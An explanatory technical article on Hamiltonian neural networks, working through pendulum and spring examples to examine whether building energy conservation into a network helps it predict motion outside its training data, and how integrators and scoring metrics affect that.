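# Does building energy conservation into a neural network help it predict motion outside its training data?

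## What is being compared, and what counts as out-of-distribution?

Physicists predict the motion of a pendulum, a planet or a box of atoms by solving equations of motion. When nobody knows the equations, or solving them takes too long, a neural network can learn from recorded examples to predict what comes next from the system's present state. Long predictions are hard because each step adds a small error to the ones before. The predicted energy often drifts up or down, even in a system whose real energy never changes. To address this, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) proposed the Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. An HNN outputs one number, a learned energy, and obtains the motion from that number's derivatives, so that the learned energy stays constant along every predicted path.

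Whether this helps outside the training data depends on which network we compare the HNN with and what "outside" means. Papers differ on both. We can define both precisely for a frictionless pendulum because it is a simple system.

### A pendulum and its energy

Take a weight on a rigid, massless rod, swinging in a plane, and choose units in which mass, length and gravity all equal 1. Two numbers describe it completely: the angle q, measured from hanging straight down, and the momentum p, which in these units is just the rate at which the angle changes. The pair (q, p) is the state. The energy of a state is

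H(q, p) = p²/2 + (1 − cos q).

The term p²/2 is the kinetic energy, and 1 − cos q is the potential energy, which here equals the weight's height above its lowest point. The pendulum has energy 0 when it hangs at rest and energy 2 when it is balanced upright at rest. *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) and *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) use this same pendulum in their experiments.

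The phase space is the set of all possible states. For the pendulum, it can be drawn as a plane with q along one axis and p along the other. Strictly speaking, it is a cylinder, because a full turn of the rod returns the angle to its starting value. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner draw it that way in *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of their textbook on numerical integration.

The function H, called the Hamiltonian, also fixes the motion, through Hamilton's equations:

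dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Here ∂H/∂p is the rate at which H changes with p when q is held fixed. For the pendulum, the equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −sin q. When the rod is released from rest in a horizontal position, its state is (π/2, 0), so dq/dt = 0 and dp/dt = −1. The angle is not yet changing, but gravity has begun to accelerate the pendulum. The two rates define an arrow at that point in phase space, and the arrows at all points form the vector field. A motion is the path that follows the arrows from a starting point.

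Energy stays constant because of the minus sign. By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt) = (sin q)(p) + (p)(−sin q) = 0.

The same two terms cancel for any H that does not explicitly depend on time, not just the pendulum's. Geometrically, the gradient of H points in the direction of steepest energy increase, and the vector field is always perpendicular to it, so a pendulum that starts on one energy contour stays on it. The MIT Press mechanics textbook that contains the section *One Degree of Freedom* describes H as a mountain range over the phase plane and the orbits as paths of constant altitude.

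Below energy 2 the contours are closed loops around the hanging position, and the pendulum swings back and forth; at energy 1 it just reaches the horizontal on either side. Above energy 2 it goes over the top and keeps rotating in one direction. The contour at exactly 2, the separatrix, divides swinging from rotating. A contour shows which states the pendulum passes through, but not when it reaches them. Two models can therefore predict the same loop with different periods, which matters a good deal when scoring them.

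### The two ordinary rivals

The most direct way to learn this motion is a next-step predictor, a network that maps the state now to the state a fixed time h later. Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, test two versions. Writing s for the state and F for the network, they are

s(t + h) = F(s(t)) and s(t + h) = s(t) + F(s(t)).

In the residual version, with the added s(t), the network has to supply only the change.

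A plain vector-field network outputs an arrow at each state, the rate of change ds/dt = F(s). A numerical integrator turns these arrows into a path by taking many small steps along the field. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called a Neural ODE, which is trained by integrating from a starting state and comparing the whole predicted trajectory with the observed one. Another option is to fit the arrows directly. Recordings usually contain states but not rates, so Kemunto and colleagues estimate the rate at each moment by subtracting the previous state from the next one and dividing by 2h, where h is the time between recorded states. They train both an HNN and a plain vector-field network on these estimates. The two networks have nearly the same architecture, with two inputs and three hidden layers of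 64 units, but the plain network has two outputs and 8,642 adjustable parameters, while the HNN has one output and 8,577 parameters.

The next-step predictor and the plain vector-field network look like different ideas, but with a fixed step they nearly coincide. The simplest integrator, Euler's method, computes

s(t + h) = s(t) + h·F(s(t)).

This differs from the residual formula only by the factor h. If h never changes, training can absorb it into the network's weights, so predicting the rate amounts to predicting the change in state. In *Hamiltonian Graph Networks with ODE Integrators*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Bapst and colleagues (2019) describe the two as the same model up to a scale factor.

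The two networks still train on slightly different targets. Suppose the pendulum is released from the horizontal with h = 0.1. The true arrow is (0, −1), which an Euler step turns into a change of (0, −0.1). The real change is about (−0.005, −0.1), because the weight starts to fall before the step is over. A next-step predictor fits the real change, while a network fitted to rates leaves that correction to the integrator. The two differ more in form when the integrator is better. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which is common in these experiments, evaluates the network at four points per step and combines the results.

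Neither competing model contains an energy function. Each predicts two rates of change for every state, with no constraint linking them, so its predicted trajectories can spiral slowly inwards or outwards where the true ones form closed loops. In an HNN, both rates come from the same scalar function, which prevents such spirals as long as the integrator is accurate.

That restriction is an inductive bias: an assumption in a model's design that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Every network needs some, since a finite set of recordings never singles out one function. Botev and colleagues give the familiar example of convolutional networks, which assume that a pattern in an image means the same thing wherever it appears. An HNN has more than one such assumption. Gruver and colleagues list four:

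- the network models rates of change, not states;
- position changes only by way of velocity (the second-order bias);
- the learned energy stays constant;
- the motion is symplectic, meaning roughly that it preserves areas in phase space.

Of the four assumptions, a plain vector-field network has only the one about rates of change. A next-step predictor has none, so when an HNN outperforms a next-step predictor, any of the four may be the reason.

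### Rollouts and how to score them

A single prediction covers one short step. To predict further ahead, the model's output is fed back in as its next input, and the resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout. The model receives no true states after the first, so its errors compound, and a rollout that starts in a region the training data covers can drift into parts of phase space it doesn't.

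Derivative error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true arrows, and measuring it requires no rollout. For the pendulum released from the horizontal, the true arrow is (0, −1). If a network outputs (0.02, −0.97), the squared error there is 0.02² + 0.03² = 0.0013. The measure is simple and takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the errors at neighbouring states will cancel or add up along a path.

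Rollout error measures how far the predicted state is from the true one after many steps, or on average over those steps. Papers define it differently, so their error values are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues divide the squared error at the final step by the variance of the true trajectory, so a value near 1 means the prediction is off by about as much as the true trajectory typically varies. Kemunto and colleagues report the plain mean squared error. Gruver and colleagues take the geometric mean of the relative error over time, which keeps a few very large late errors from dominating the result.

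All of these are sensitive to timing. Suppose a model predicts a pendulum's swing correctly except that the period is 1 per cent too long. After fifty swings it is half a period out, so the predicted pendulum is on the left when the real one is on the right. The rollout error is then close to the maximum possible for a bounded motion, even though the orbit has the right shape. For this reason, Li and colleagues add a second score on some of their systems that compares only the turning points of the motion. They read wrong turning points as evidence that the energy surface has the wrong shape, and they treat reaching the right turning points late as a milder fault.

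Energy drift is the change in true energy along a rollout that should keep it constant. Kemunto and colleagues take the largest value of |H(t) − H(0)|, computing H from the true energy formula rather than the network's learned energy. Timing doesn't affect this measure, which is useful but also a weakness, because a network that predicted a pendulum frozen in mid-air would have zero drift. Low drift is therefore useful only if the rollout error is also tolerable.

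Valid prediction time is the time until a rollout's error first exceeds a chosen threshold. Botev and colleagues, who work with images, set the threshold at a mean squared pixel error of 0.025 and divide the time by the length of the test trajectory, so a score of 1 means the error never exceeded the threshold. The score is easy to interpret, but it depends on the choice of threshold. *Position* (2026), which argues for a dynamical-systems view of time-series forecasting, says that thresholds for normalised error are commonly set between 0.3 and 0.5. It calls these choices arbitrary and urges great care with evaluations that rely on them.

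### Five kinds of test

Machine-learning researchers call test data out-of-distribution when it comes from conditions the training data doesn't cover. For a moving system, this can happen in several ways, which require very different abilities from a model.

The mildest out-of-distribution test is a longer time span. Kemunto and colleagues train on trajectories of 10 time units, which is more than one full swing for every start they allow, and predict out to 100, or about sixteen swings. Gruver and colleagues predict out to twenty times the training length. If the prediction is right, a pendulum reaches no new states in the extra time, because each swing passes through the same states as the first. The test therefore measures how errors accumulate.

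The next kind of test uses new starting states within the training energy range. Li and colleagues train on sixteen energies evenly spaced from 0.05 to 4, with eight starting states at each, and then test from unused states at energies 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. A test orbit at energy 0.5 lies between training orbits at about 0.31 and 0.58, so the network has to interpolate between them. Other papers define the training region by a box instead of by energy. *Learning Deterministic and Stochastic Forced Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) averages errors over 49 new starting states on a grid inside the square where q and p both lie between −1 and 1. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) uses test points placed at random in a box around the training trajectories.

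The two shifts often occur together. Kemunto and colleagues start their long rollouts from held-out states, so both the time span and the starting point are new. Li and colleagues separate the two shifts by using test rollouts of 200 steps, which are shorter than their 300-step training trajectories.

Many papers call success on either test "generalisation". Greydanus and colleagues write that their model "generalizes better than a regular neural network", and they draw the training and test pendulums from the same range of energies. This use of the word is legitimate, since in machine learning it ordinarily means good performance on unseen examples of the same kind. But neither test starts from a state outside the trained region, and a rollout leaves that region only through its own errors. The tests therefore don't measure whether the network can predict the pendulum's motion at speeds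 it wasn't trained on, though a reader could take "generalisation" to mean that.

Tests at energies above the training range do measure prediction outside the training data. Li and colleagues train at energies up to 4 and test at 6 and 8. At energy 4, the pendulum is fastest at the bottom of its circle, where its momentum is √8, or about 2.83. At energy 6, it has that same momentum at the top, where it is slowest. The whole orbit at energy 6 is therefore at or above the highest speed in the training data, and no example constrains the network's output along it. The network's predictions there depend on its design and on how its fit happens to extend. The upper limit of the training range also matters. Energies up to 4 include rotation, so the tests at 6 and 8 involve faster versions of a motion already in the training data. If a network were trained only on swinging pendulums and tested at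 energy 3, its training data would contain no examples of the kind of motion being tested.

For the pendulum, energy is a good guide to whether a state is new, because each energy has at most two contours, one for each direction of rotation. Energy is a worse guide for systems with more moving parts. Li and colleagues multiply the test states of a system of two coupled oscillators by 1.5, and only 9 of the 30 states then exceed the largest training energy. The others swing more widely than before, but at energies that the training data still cover.

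A test can also change the size of the system or the time step. Hanging a second pendulum from the first gives a state of four numbers, which a network with two inputs cannot accept. Only a model built from reusable parts can take such a test. A graph network is one example, because it applies the same small networks to every particle and every pair of particles. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues use graph networks for particles joined by springs. They generated systems of 2 to 15 particles, but trained on and reported results for systems of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9. Their time-step test is more probing. They train with a step of 0.1 and test with steps from 0.005 to 0.5. The physics is the same at every step size. A vector-field model can use the new step directly in its integrator, while a next-step predictor has to take the step as an extra input and learn its effect. If a network has learned the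 rates of change, a modestly different step should reduce its accuracy only a little.

The last kind of test changes the type of system, typically by adding friction. Botev and colleagues subtract a term proportional to velocity from the momentum equation, which for this pendulum gives dp/dt = −sin q − λp, where λ sets the strength of the friction. The terms in the earlier chain rule then no longer cancel, and dH/dt = −λp². The pendulum loses energy whenever it moves, so its orbit crosses the contours and spirals down to rest. Botev and colleagues both train and test their models on the damped motion, so the test data are not out-of-distribution in the statistical sense. However, the HNN assumes that energy is conserved, which is false for this system, and more recordings of the same damped pendulum will not remove that mismatch.

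## How is energy conservation built into a network?

All the guarantees of a Hamiltonian neural network follow from one design choice: both rates of change come from a single output, Ĥ(q, p). (The hat marks a learned quantity; H without a hat is still the true energy.)

### From a state to an arrow

For the pendulum released from the horizontal, the HNN takes the state (π/2, 0) and passes its two numbers through ordinary layers to produce a single number, Ĥ, say 1.3. Greydanus and colleagues used three layers with 200 hidden units and a smooth activation function, tanh. The prediction depends only on how Ĥ would change if the angle q or the momentum p changed slightly. Automatic differentiation computes these derivatives exactly by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. If ∂Ĥ/∂q = 0.97 and ∂Ĥ/∂p = 0.02, Hamilton's equations give the arrow (0.02, −0.97).

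The same rule has a compact form that covers any number of coordinates. Let s be the state, with all positions first and all momenta after them, and let ∇Ĥ be the list of derivatives in the same order. Then

ds/dt = J∇Ĥ(s), where J = [0, I; −I, 0].

Here I is the identity matrix, and the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. For the pendulum, J rotates a pair (a, b) a quarter turn clockwise to (b, −a), so the arrow points along a contour of Ĥ.

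Training compares this arrow with the recorded rates. For one recorded state, the loss in squared form is

loss = (∂Ĥ/∂p − dq/dt)² + (∂Ĥ/∂q + dp/dt)².

The plus sign in the second bracket comes from the minus sign in Hamilton's equations. For a single state, the loss is the squared error in the predicted derivatives, 0.0013 in this example, so a plain network that predicted the same derivatives would have the same loss.

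The training data don't include the energy of any state, so the network has to learn a function Ĥ whose slopes fit the observed motion. Adding a constant to Ĥ doesn't change its slopes, so the observed motion can't determine that constant. *Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Khoo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fixes it with an extra loss term that sets Ĥ to a chosen value at one state.

If the recordings don't include rates of change, the network can be trained by numerically integrating its predicted rates and comparing the resulting trajectory with the recorded one, as with a Neural ODE. *Symplectic ODE-Net* (Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty, 2019) compares only a few predicted steps at a time, because an untrained network's errors accumulate so quickly that including points further ahead makes training hard.

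Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics*, trace the idea to work by Howse and colleagues in 1995 and Seung and colleagues in 1997.

### Why the learned energy cannot change

The cancellation that keeps the true energy constant works for Ĥ too, in any number of coordinates. Along a path that follows the network's own arrows,

dĤ/dt = ∇Ĥᵀ (ds/dt) = ∇Ĥᵀ J ∇Ĥ.

The right-hand side has the form vᵀJv. This is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, vᵀJᵀv. Because J is antisymmetric (Jᵀ = −J), the transpose is also equal to −vᵀJv. The number therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero.

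This argument does not depend on training. An HNN with random weights conserves its Ĥ as strictly as a trained one, and a trained one conserves it at energies far above any in the data. This is the main reason to hope that the design helps outside the training distribution. However, conservation alone does not ensure accurate predictions, since the random network conserves a function unrelated to pendulums.

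The motion is also symplectic, so for the pendulum a small patch of starting states keeps its area as it moves. The area would grow or shrink at a rate given by the divergence of the vector field, which here is

∂/∂q(∂Ĥ/∂p) − ∂/∂p(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0,

because the order of differentiation makes no difference. This rules out the inward spirals that a plain network can produce, since they would shrink the patch. With more coordinates the condition is stricter than keeping volume constant. If the matrix A describes how small changes in the starting state alter the later state, then AᵀJA = J.

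The input (q, p) must consist of a position and its canonical momentum, but many datasets record velocity instead. For a body of constant mass, the two differ only in scale. In *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020) tested an HNN on a problem modelled on special relativity, where momentum is not proportional to velocity. It succeeded with canonical momentum and failed with velocity, because the true motion does not preserve area in the plane of position and velocity, so no choice of Ĥ can generate it there.

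### Putting more physics into the energy

A single generic network may learn any smooth function of q and p. Most variants narrow the choice.

A common restriction is to assume a separable Hamiltonian, Ĥ = K(p) + V(q), with one network for each term. *Symplectic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this form. The pendulum fits it exactly, with K = p²/2 and V = 1 − cos q. The learned energy still stays constant, and the rate of change of position now depends only on momentum, and that of momentum only on position.

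Separability can therefore let a model predict motion somewhat above its training energies, but only for new combinations of angles and momenta that appear separately in its training data. Suppose the recordings include the state (π/2, 0), with rates (0, −1), and the state (0, 1), with rates (1, 0). In a separable system, these two determine the rates at the unrecorded state (π/2, 1), which are (1, −1). The recorded states have energies 1 and 0.5, and the new one has energy 1.5. But recordings up to energy 1 don't cover the full orbit at energy 1.5, because they stop at a momentum of about 1.41 and the orbit reaches √3, or about 1.73.

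Khoo and colleagues use this recombination to create extra training data. They also try a loss term that penalises the mixed derivative ∂²Ĥ/∂q∂p, which is zero for a separable energy. Only the version with two networks joined at the output makes that derivative exactly zero everywhere.

Many mechanical systems are not separable. In a double pendulum, the kinetic energy depends on the angle between the rods as well as on the momenta. Symplectic ODE-Net handles such systems with

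Ĥ = ½ pᵀM⁻¹(q)p + V(q),

where M(q) is the mass matrix, which relates velocity to momentum through p = M(q)·dq/dt. One network supplies V and another supplies the inverse of M. To keep kinetic energy from going negative, the mass network outputs a triangular matrix L, and the model uses the product LLᵀ. Learning M also removes the need for recorded momenta, a point that Finzi, Wang and Wilson (2020), in *Simplifying Hamiltonian and Lagrangian Neural Networks via Explicit Constraints*, make as well.

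The quadratic form limits which systems the network can model. It covers rigid bodies, which includes most of robotics, but Cranmer and colleagues note that it excludes a charged particle in a magnetic field and an object moving near the speed of light. The mass matrix can also make training unstable. Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Benchmarking Energy-Conserving Neural Networks for Learning Dynamics from Data*, found that the matrix tends to be ill-conditioned at the start of training, meaning that small errors in its entries cause large errors in its inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small positive constant to its diagonal entries.

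Finzi and colleagues describe each body in Cartesian coordinates, so that the mass matrix is constant rather than varying with position, and impose the rods and joints as explicit equations. Someone has to write those equations for each system. In the benchmark of ten models on three pendulum systems and a gyroscope, the two with explicit constraints had the lowest error throughout. All ten conserve a learned energy, so conservation cannot explain why those two did better.

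### Learning a Lagrangian instead

Lagrangian networks work with velocity from the start. The Lagrangian is a function L(q, v) of position and velocity v = dq/dt, usually kinetic energy minus potential energy. The motion satisfies the Euler–Lagrange equation,

d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q.

Expanding the left-hand side and solving for the acceleration gives

dv/dt = (∂²L/∂v²)⁻¹ [∂L/∂q − (∂²L/∂q∂v)v].

For the pendulum, L = v²/2 − (1 − cos q). The second derivative in v is 1, the mixed derivative is 0, and the formula returns −sin q, as it should. A Lagrangian neural network replaces L with a network, L̂, and trains the resulting acceleration against the observed one. It conserves the learned energy Ê = v·∂L̂/∂v − L̂. Differentiating Ê along a path, the terms that contain acceleration cancel, and what remains is

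dÊ/dt = v·[d/dt(∂L̂/∂v) − ∂L̂/∂q],

which the Euler–Lagrange equation makes zero.

*On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) presents this design as an answer to the HNN's dependence on canonical coordinates. It requires more computation than the HNN because the formula uses second derivatives of the network, even before training differentiates the loss, and a matrix inverse, for which the computation grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. The activation function also matters because ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces, has a second derivative of zero. Cranmer and colleagues found that the smooth softplus function worked best.

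The main test compared a Lagrangian network with a plain network on a double pendulum. After training on 600,000 random starting states, the two had almost the same loss, 0.073 and 0.074. The average error in true energy over 100-step rollouts from 40 starting states was 0.4 per cent of the maximum potential energy for the Lagrangian network and 8 per cent for the plain one. Since both networks fitted individual accelerations about equally well, the difference must come from how their errors add up along a path.

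A learned Lagrangian is harder to interpret than a learned Hamiltonian because different Lagrangians can produce the same motion. Multiplying L by a non-zero constant, or adding a constant, leaves the motion unchanged, as Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019) note in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*. So does adding a term such as qv, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the Euler–Lagrange equation. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) attributes the mismatch between its learned and true Lagrangians to this kind of ambiguity.

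Deep Lagrangian Networks restrict L to a quadratic kinetic energy with a learned mass matrix, minus a learned potential. This is useful in robotics because the same weights can predict either the acceleration that a given force produces or the force that a desired acceleration requires (Lutter and Peters, 2021, *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models*).

In 2026 the generic network and the kinetic–potential pair are still the usual starting points. Friedl, Jaquier and colleagues (2026) build on both in *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale*. They say HNNs have so far been limited to systems of 2 to 5 dimensions, which is generally fair, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a chain of 20 masses in 2019.

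### What the integrator adds or spoils

The proof that energy is conserved assumes that the state follows the network's vector field exactly. A computer approximates this motion in finite time steps, and a poor integration method can make the energy change even if the network has learned the energy function perfectly.

For small swings, the pendulum's energy is close to (q² + p²)/2. If an HNN has learned exactly this function, one Euler step of length h moves the state to (q + hp, p − hq) and multiplies its energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step. After 100 steps, or about one and a half swings, it is 2.7 times its starting value.

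The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method conserves energy far better, but not exactly. For the same system, it loses about h⁶/72 of the energy per step. With h = 0.1, that is roughly one part in 70 million. With h = 0.5, it is 0.02 per cent, which adds up to a loss of about 19 per cent over 1,000 steps. Greydanus and colleagues used an adaptive Runge–Kutta method with an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹, so the integrator probably contributed little to the errors in their rollouts.

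Symplectic integrators take a different approach. The best known is leapfrog, also called Verlet. For a separable energy, one step is

p½ = p − (h/2)V′(q),
q_new = q + hK′(p½),
p_new = p½ − (h/2)V′(q_new).

Each line shifts one variable by an amount that depends only on the other. Such a shift is a shear, like sliding the cards in a deck, and it preserves area exactly. For small swings, leapfrog keeps p² + (1 − h²/4)q² constant rather than the true energy, (q² + p²)/2. With h = 0.1, the true energy therefore fluctuates by about 0.25 per cent but never drifts. More generally, a symplectic method closely follows the exact motion of a slightly different Hamiltonian, called the modified Hamiltonian, so its energy error stays small for a long time.

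These explicit formulas are symplectic only for a separable energy. If we replace V′(q) with ∂Ĥ/∂q, which may also depend on p, the first line multiplies areas by 1 − (h/2)∂²Ĥ/∂q∂p. In a generic HNN, that mixed derivative is rarely exactly zero, even when the network learns a separable system such as the pendulum, so using Verlet does not make the rollout symplectic. This matters for a later section, which describes a failed test of a generic HNN with Verlet.

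The implicit midpoint rule works for any Hamiltonian:

s_new = s + hJ∇Ĥ((s + s_new)/2).

The unknown new state appears on both sides of the formula, so the computer has to solve for it. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* starts from a quick explicit guess and refines it by applying the formula repeatedly, computing another gradient of the network each time. For the small swings, the midpoint rule conserves energy exactly, but the predicted motion is too slow by a fraction of about h²/12. With a step of h = 0.1, the predicted pendulum is half a period late after about 600 swings. The same paper cites a theorem that no method with a fixed step can preserve both the energy and the symplectic structure unless it reproduces the exact solution.

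Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Nonseparable Symplectic Neural Networks*, run two coupled copies of the system. This allows an explicit symplectic method, which avoids solving an equation at each step, even when the energy is not separable. The drawback, according to *Learning Hamiltonian Systems with Pseudo-symplectic Neural Network* (2025), is that the phase space has twice as many dimensions.

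The integrator matters during training as well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained separable HNNs and plain vector-field networks on their chain of 20 masses, using recorded states without noise. When they used Euler's method for both training and testing, the HNN's predictions soon diverged from the true motion, while the plain network's were qualitatively reasonable. The HNN did better with leapfrog for testing alone, and much better with leapfrog for both training and testing.

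A plausible explanation for the HNN's worse result with Euler's method is that it can't correct the method's error. Euler's method pushes orbits outwards. A plain network trained through Euler steps can learn arrows that lean slightly inwards and cancel the push, but an HNN can't, because its arrows must run along the contours of Ĥ. Comparing the two networks therefore also tests the integrator.

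An HNN trained with a symplectic integrator may compensate for the integrator's error by learning a modified Hamiltonian whose discrete steps match the data better than those of the true one. On a three-body problem, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that their learned Hamiltonian could give better predictions than the true equations solved with the same step length. But the correction is specific to one integrator and one step length h, so anyone who wants to change the step length or interpret the learned Ĥ as a physical energy has to remove it. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* removes it after training, using a formula whose leading term is proportional to h², and gets closer to the true Hamiltonian.

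### Symplectic steps without an energy

Since leapfrog is a sequence of shears, a network can learn the shears directly instead of learning an energy function. The network in *SympNets* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this and, like a next-step predictor, maps the current state to the state one time step later. Each layer changes only the positions or only the momenta, adding the gradient of a learned function of the other. This makes every layer, and therefore the whole network, symplectic whatever its weights.

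Jin and colleagues prove that SympNets can approximate any symplectic map, separable or not, given suitable activation functions. SympNets predict quickly because they don't need to compute derivatives or run an integrator. In *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems*, Tapley (2024) builds the layers from known integrators and reports that the resulting networks are often several orders of magnitude more accurate than existing designs and take less computation to train.

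A SympNet is guaranteed to preserve phase-space area exactly, but unlike an HNN it does not output an energy, and a symplectic map need not conserve one. Chen, Feng and colleagues give the example of the standard map from accelerator physics, which is symplectic but does not come from a single Hamiltonian on the whole phase space. When the time step is short, a SympNet that has learned a pendulum should still keep the pendulum's energy nearly constant, for the same reason that leapfrog does. The basic SympNet works only at the step length it was trained on, but an extended version accepts irregular steps.

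The table compares these designs with a plain network. For every design except the SympNet, the second column assumes exact integration.

| Design | What stays constant | What the user must know in advance | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector-field network | Nothing by construction | A complete set of state variables | None |
| One scalar network (HNN) | Learned energy; phase-space area | Canonical momenta; that the system conserves energy | A gradient for every arrow; second derivatives in training |
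| Separate kinetic and potential networks | As for the HNN; explicit leapfrog also preserves area | As for the HNN, and that the energy is separable | As for the HNN, with two networks to train |
| Quadratic kinetic term with learned mass matrix | As for the HNN; kinetic energy cannot be negative | That kinetic energy is quadratic in momentum; velocities can replace momenta | A network for the mass matrix; less stable training |
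| Lagrangian network | Learned energy computed from L̂ | Positions and velocities; that the system conserves energy | Second derivatives for every arrow; a matrix inverse |
| SympNet | Phase-space area; no explicit energy | Canonical momenta; the time step, in the basic version | No gradient or integrator in prediction; retraining for a new step in the basic version |

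## What does conserving a learned energy guarantee about the true one?

An HNN keeps its learned energy Ĥ constant, but this only helps if Ĥ resembles the true energy H. An approximately correct Ĥ limits how far the true energy can drift, though it does much less for the accuracy of the predicted state. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* that near-conservation of a learned energy implies nothing about the physical energy unless the two are equal. Taken literally, this is too strict. It would leave every HNN with no guarantee, because a trained Ĥ is never exactly right.

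### Two models of a spring, each wrong by 0.1 per cent

A mass on a spring, in units where the mass and the stiffness both equal 1, has energy H = (q² + p²)/2, so its energy contours are circles. The true motion, dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, goes round these circles at one radian per unit of time. Suppose two learned models each have an error of size ε = 0.001.

The first is a plain vector field whose error points outwards:

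dq/dt = p + εq,  dp/dt = −q + εp.

Its true energy H changes at the rate q(p + εq) + p(−q + εp) = ε(q² + p²) = 2εH, so it grows as e^(2εt). By t = 1000, after about 159 swings, it is e² ≈ 7.4 times its starting value.

The second is an HNN that has learned a spring 0.1 per cent too stiff:

Ĥ = ((1 + ε)q² + p²)/2, so dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −(1 + ε)q.

At any state, the field that conserves a learned energy has an error vector no larger than the plain field's. Along the conserving field's orbit, the true energy changes at the rate −εqp, which is positive on half the orbit and negative on the other half, so the gains and losses cancel over each swing. The table compares the two fields at t = 1000, starting from q = 1 and p = 0.

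| At t = 1000 | Plain field | HNN |
|---|---|---|
| True energy, relative to the start | 7.4 | Between 1 and 1.001 |
| Size of the swing, relative to the start | 2.7 | 1 |
| Timing error | None | 0.5 radians |
| Distance from the true state | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The plain field oscillates at exactly the right frequency, but its orbit is far too large. The HNN's orbit is almost right, but it oscillates too fast by a factor of √(1 + ε) ≈ 1.0005 because its learned spring is too stiff. Conservation removes the lasting drift across energy contours but doesn't correct the timing error along them. For example, an HNN that had learned Ĥ = 2H would conserve the true energy exactly while moving at twice the right speed. How much the true energy varies during the motion depends only on the shape of the learned contours, whereas the speed depends on how steeply Ĥ rises between them.

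Both faults can arise even with perfect recordings, because a model trained with a symplectic integrator learns a modified Hamiltonian. Hu, Martín de Diego and colleagues (2026) calculate this Hamiltonian for two integrators in *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods*. They use kernel methods, but the calculation also applies to neural networks. For the spring with a time step of 0.1, the implicit midpoint rule leads to about 1.0008H, which has the right contours but makes the motion slightly too fast. Symplectic Euler, a cruder relative of leapfrog, adds a term of about 0.05qp to the energy. This turns the contours into tilted ellipses, so the true energy oscillates by about 5 per cent either side of its middle value, without drifting. More recordings at the same time step would not remove either error.

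Wang and colleagues tested the cause of the drift on coupled oscillators. The force on these is −Kq, where K is a stiffness matrix, and it comes from an energy function only if K is symmetric. They contaminated the training forces with a small component that no energy function can produce, then fitted one model with K unrestricted and another with K forced to be symmetric. Without contamination, both models had true-energy errors of at most 0.002. With contamination fractions of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10, the unrestricted model's error rose to 0.35, 0.94 and 4.30, while the symmetric model's stayed near 0.0008. The real oscillators had a symmetric K, so the restriction was correct by construction. Still, as with the spring, drift depended less on the size of the force error than on whether an energy function could have produced it.

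### A bound that grows with time

Gruver and colleagues derive a limit on the energy drift of any model, Hamiltonian or not. Let e(s) be the difference between the learned arrow and the true one at state s, and suppose that it is never longer than δ. Along the model's own rollout,

dH/dt = ∇Hᵀ(J∇H + e) = ∇Hᵀe,

because the first term vanishes, as it does for the true motion. The remaining term is at most ‖∇H‖ times δ, so after a time T

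|H(T) − H(0)| ≤ Tδ sup‖∇H‖,

where sup denotes the largest value over the region that the rollout visits.

For the plain spring model, whose orbit reaches a radius of 2.7, this bound limits the energy change to 7.4 at t = 1000. The actual increase is 3.2, from 0.5 to 3.7, so the bound is fairly tight. For the HNN the limit is about 1, although the true energy has changed by no more than 0.0005. The bound is valid for an HNN but does not use the fact that Ĥ is constant.

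Hu and colleagues derive the same inequality and say that an unconstrained field will generically show this linear growth, as a non-symplectic integrator does. But if a plain network's errors push small orbits outwards and large ones inwards, the rollout settles on a loop in between, and its energy stops changing at some wrong value. The network's design does not ensure that this happens.

### Does a small slope error keep Ĥ close to H?

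For an HNN, a different argument suggests a limit that doesn't grow with time. Write D(s) = Ĥ(s) − H(s) for the mismatch between the two energies. Ĥ is constant along the rollout, so the true energy can change only by as much as D does:

H(T) − H(0) = D(0) − D(T).

If D stays within Δ of some constant everywhere, the drift is at most 2Δ, however long the rollout is. Hu and colleagues point out that D needs to be nearly constant only along the learned contour that the rollout follows.

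Gruver and colleagues present this argument and reject it. Training fits only the slopes of Ĥ, and they object that small errors in slope can add up to a very large difference in value. A small δ would then imply nothing about Δ, and an HNN that fits the data well could still fail to conserve the true energy.

The objection holds in unlimited space, but slope errors add up only over distance. With a slope error of 0.001, the difference between Ĥ and H can change by 1 only over a distance of at least 1000. The spring's whole orbit fits in a disc 2 units across, so the difference can change only slightly there.

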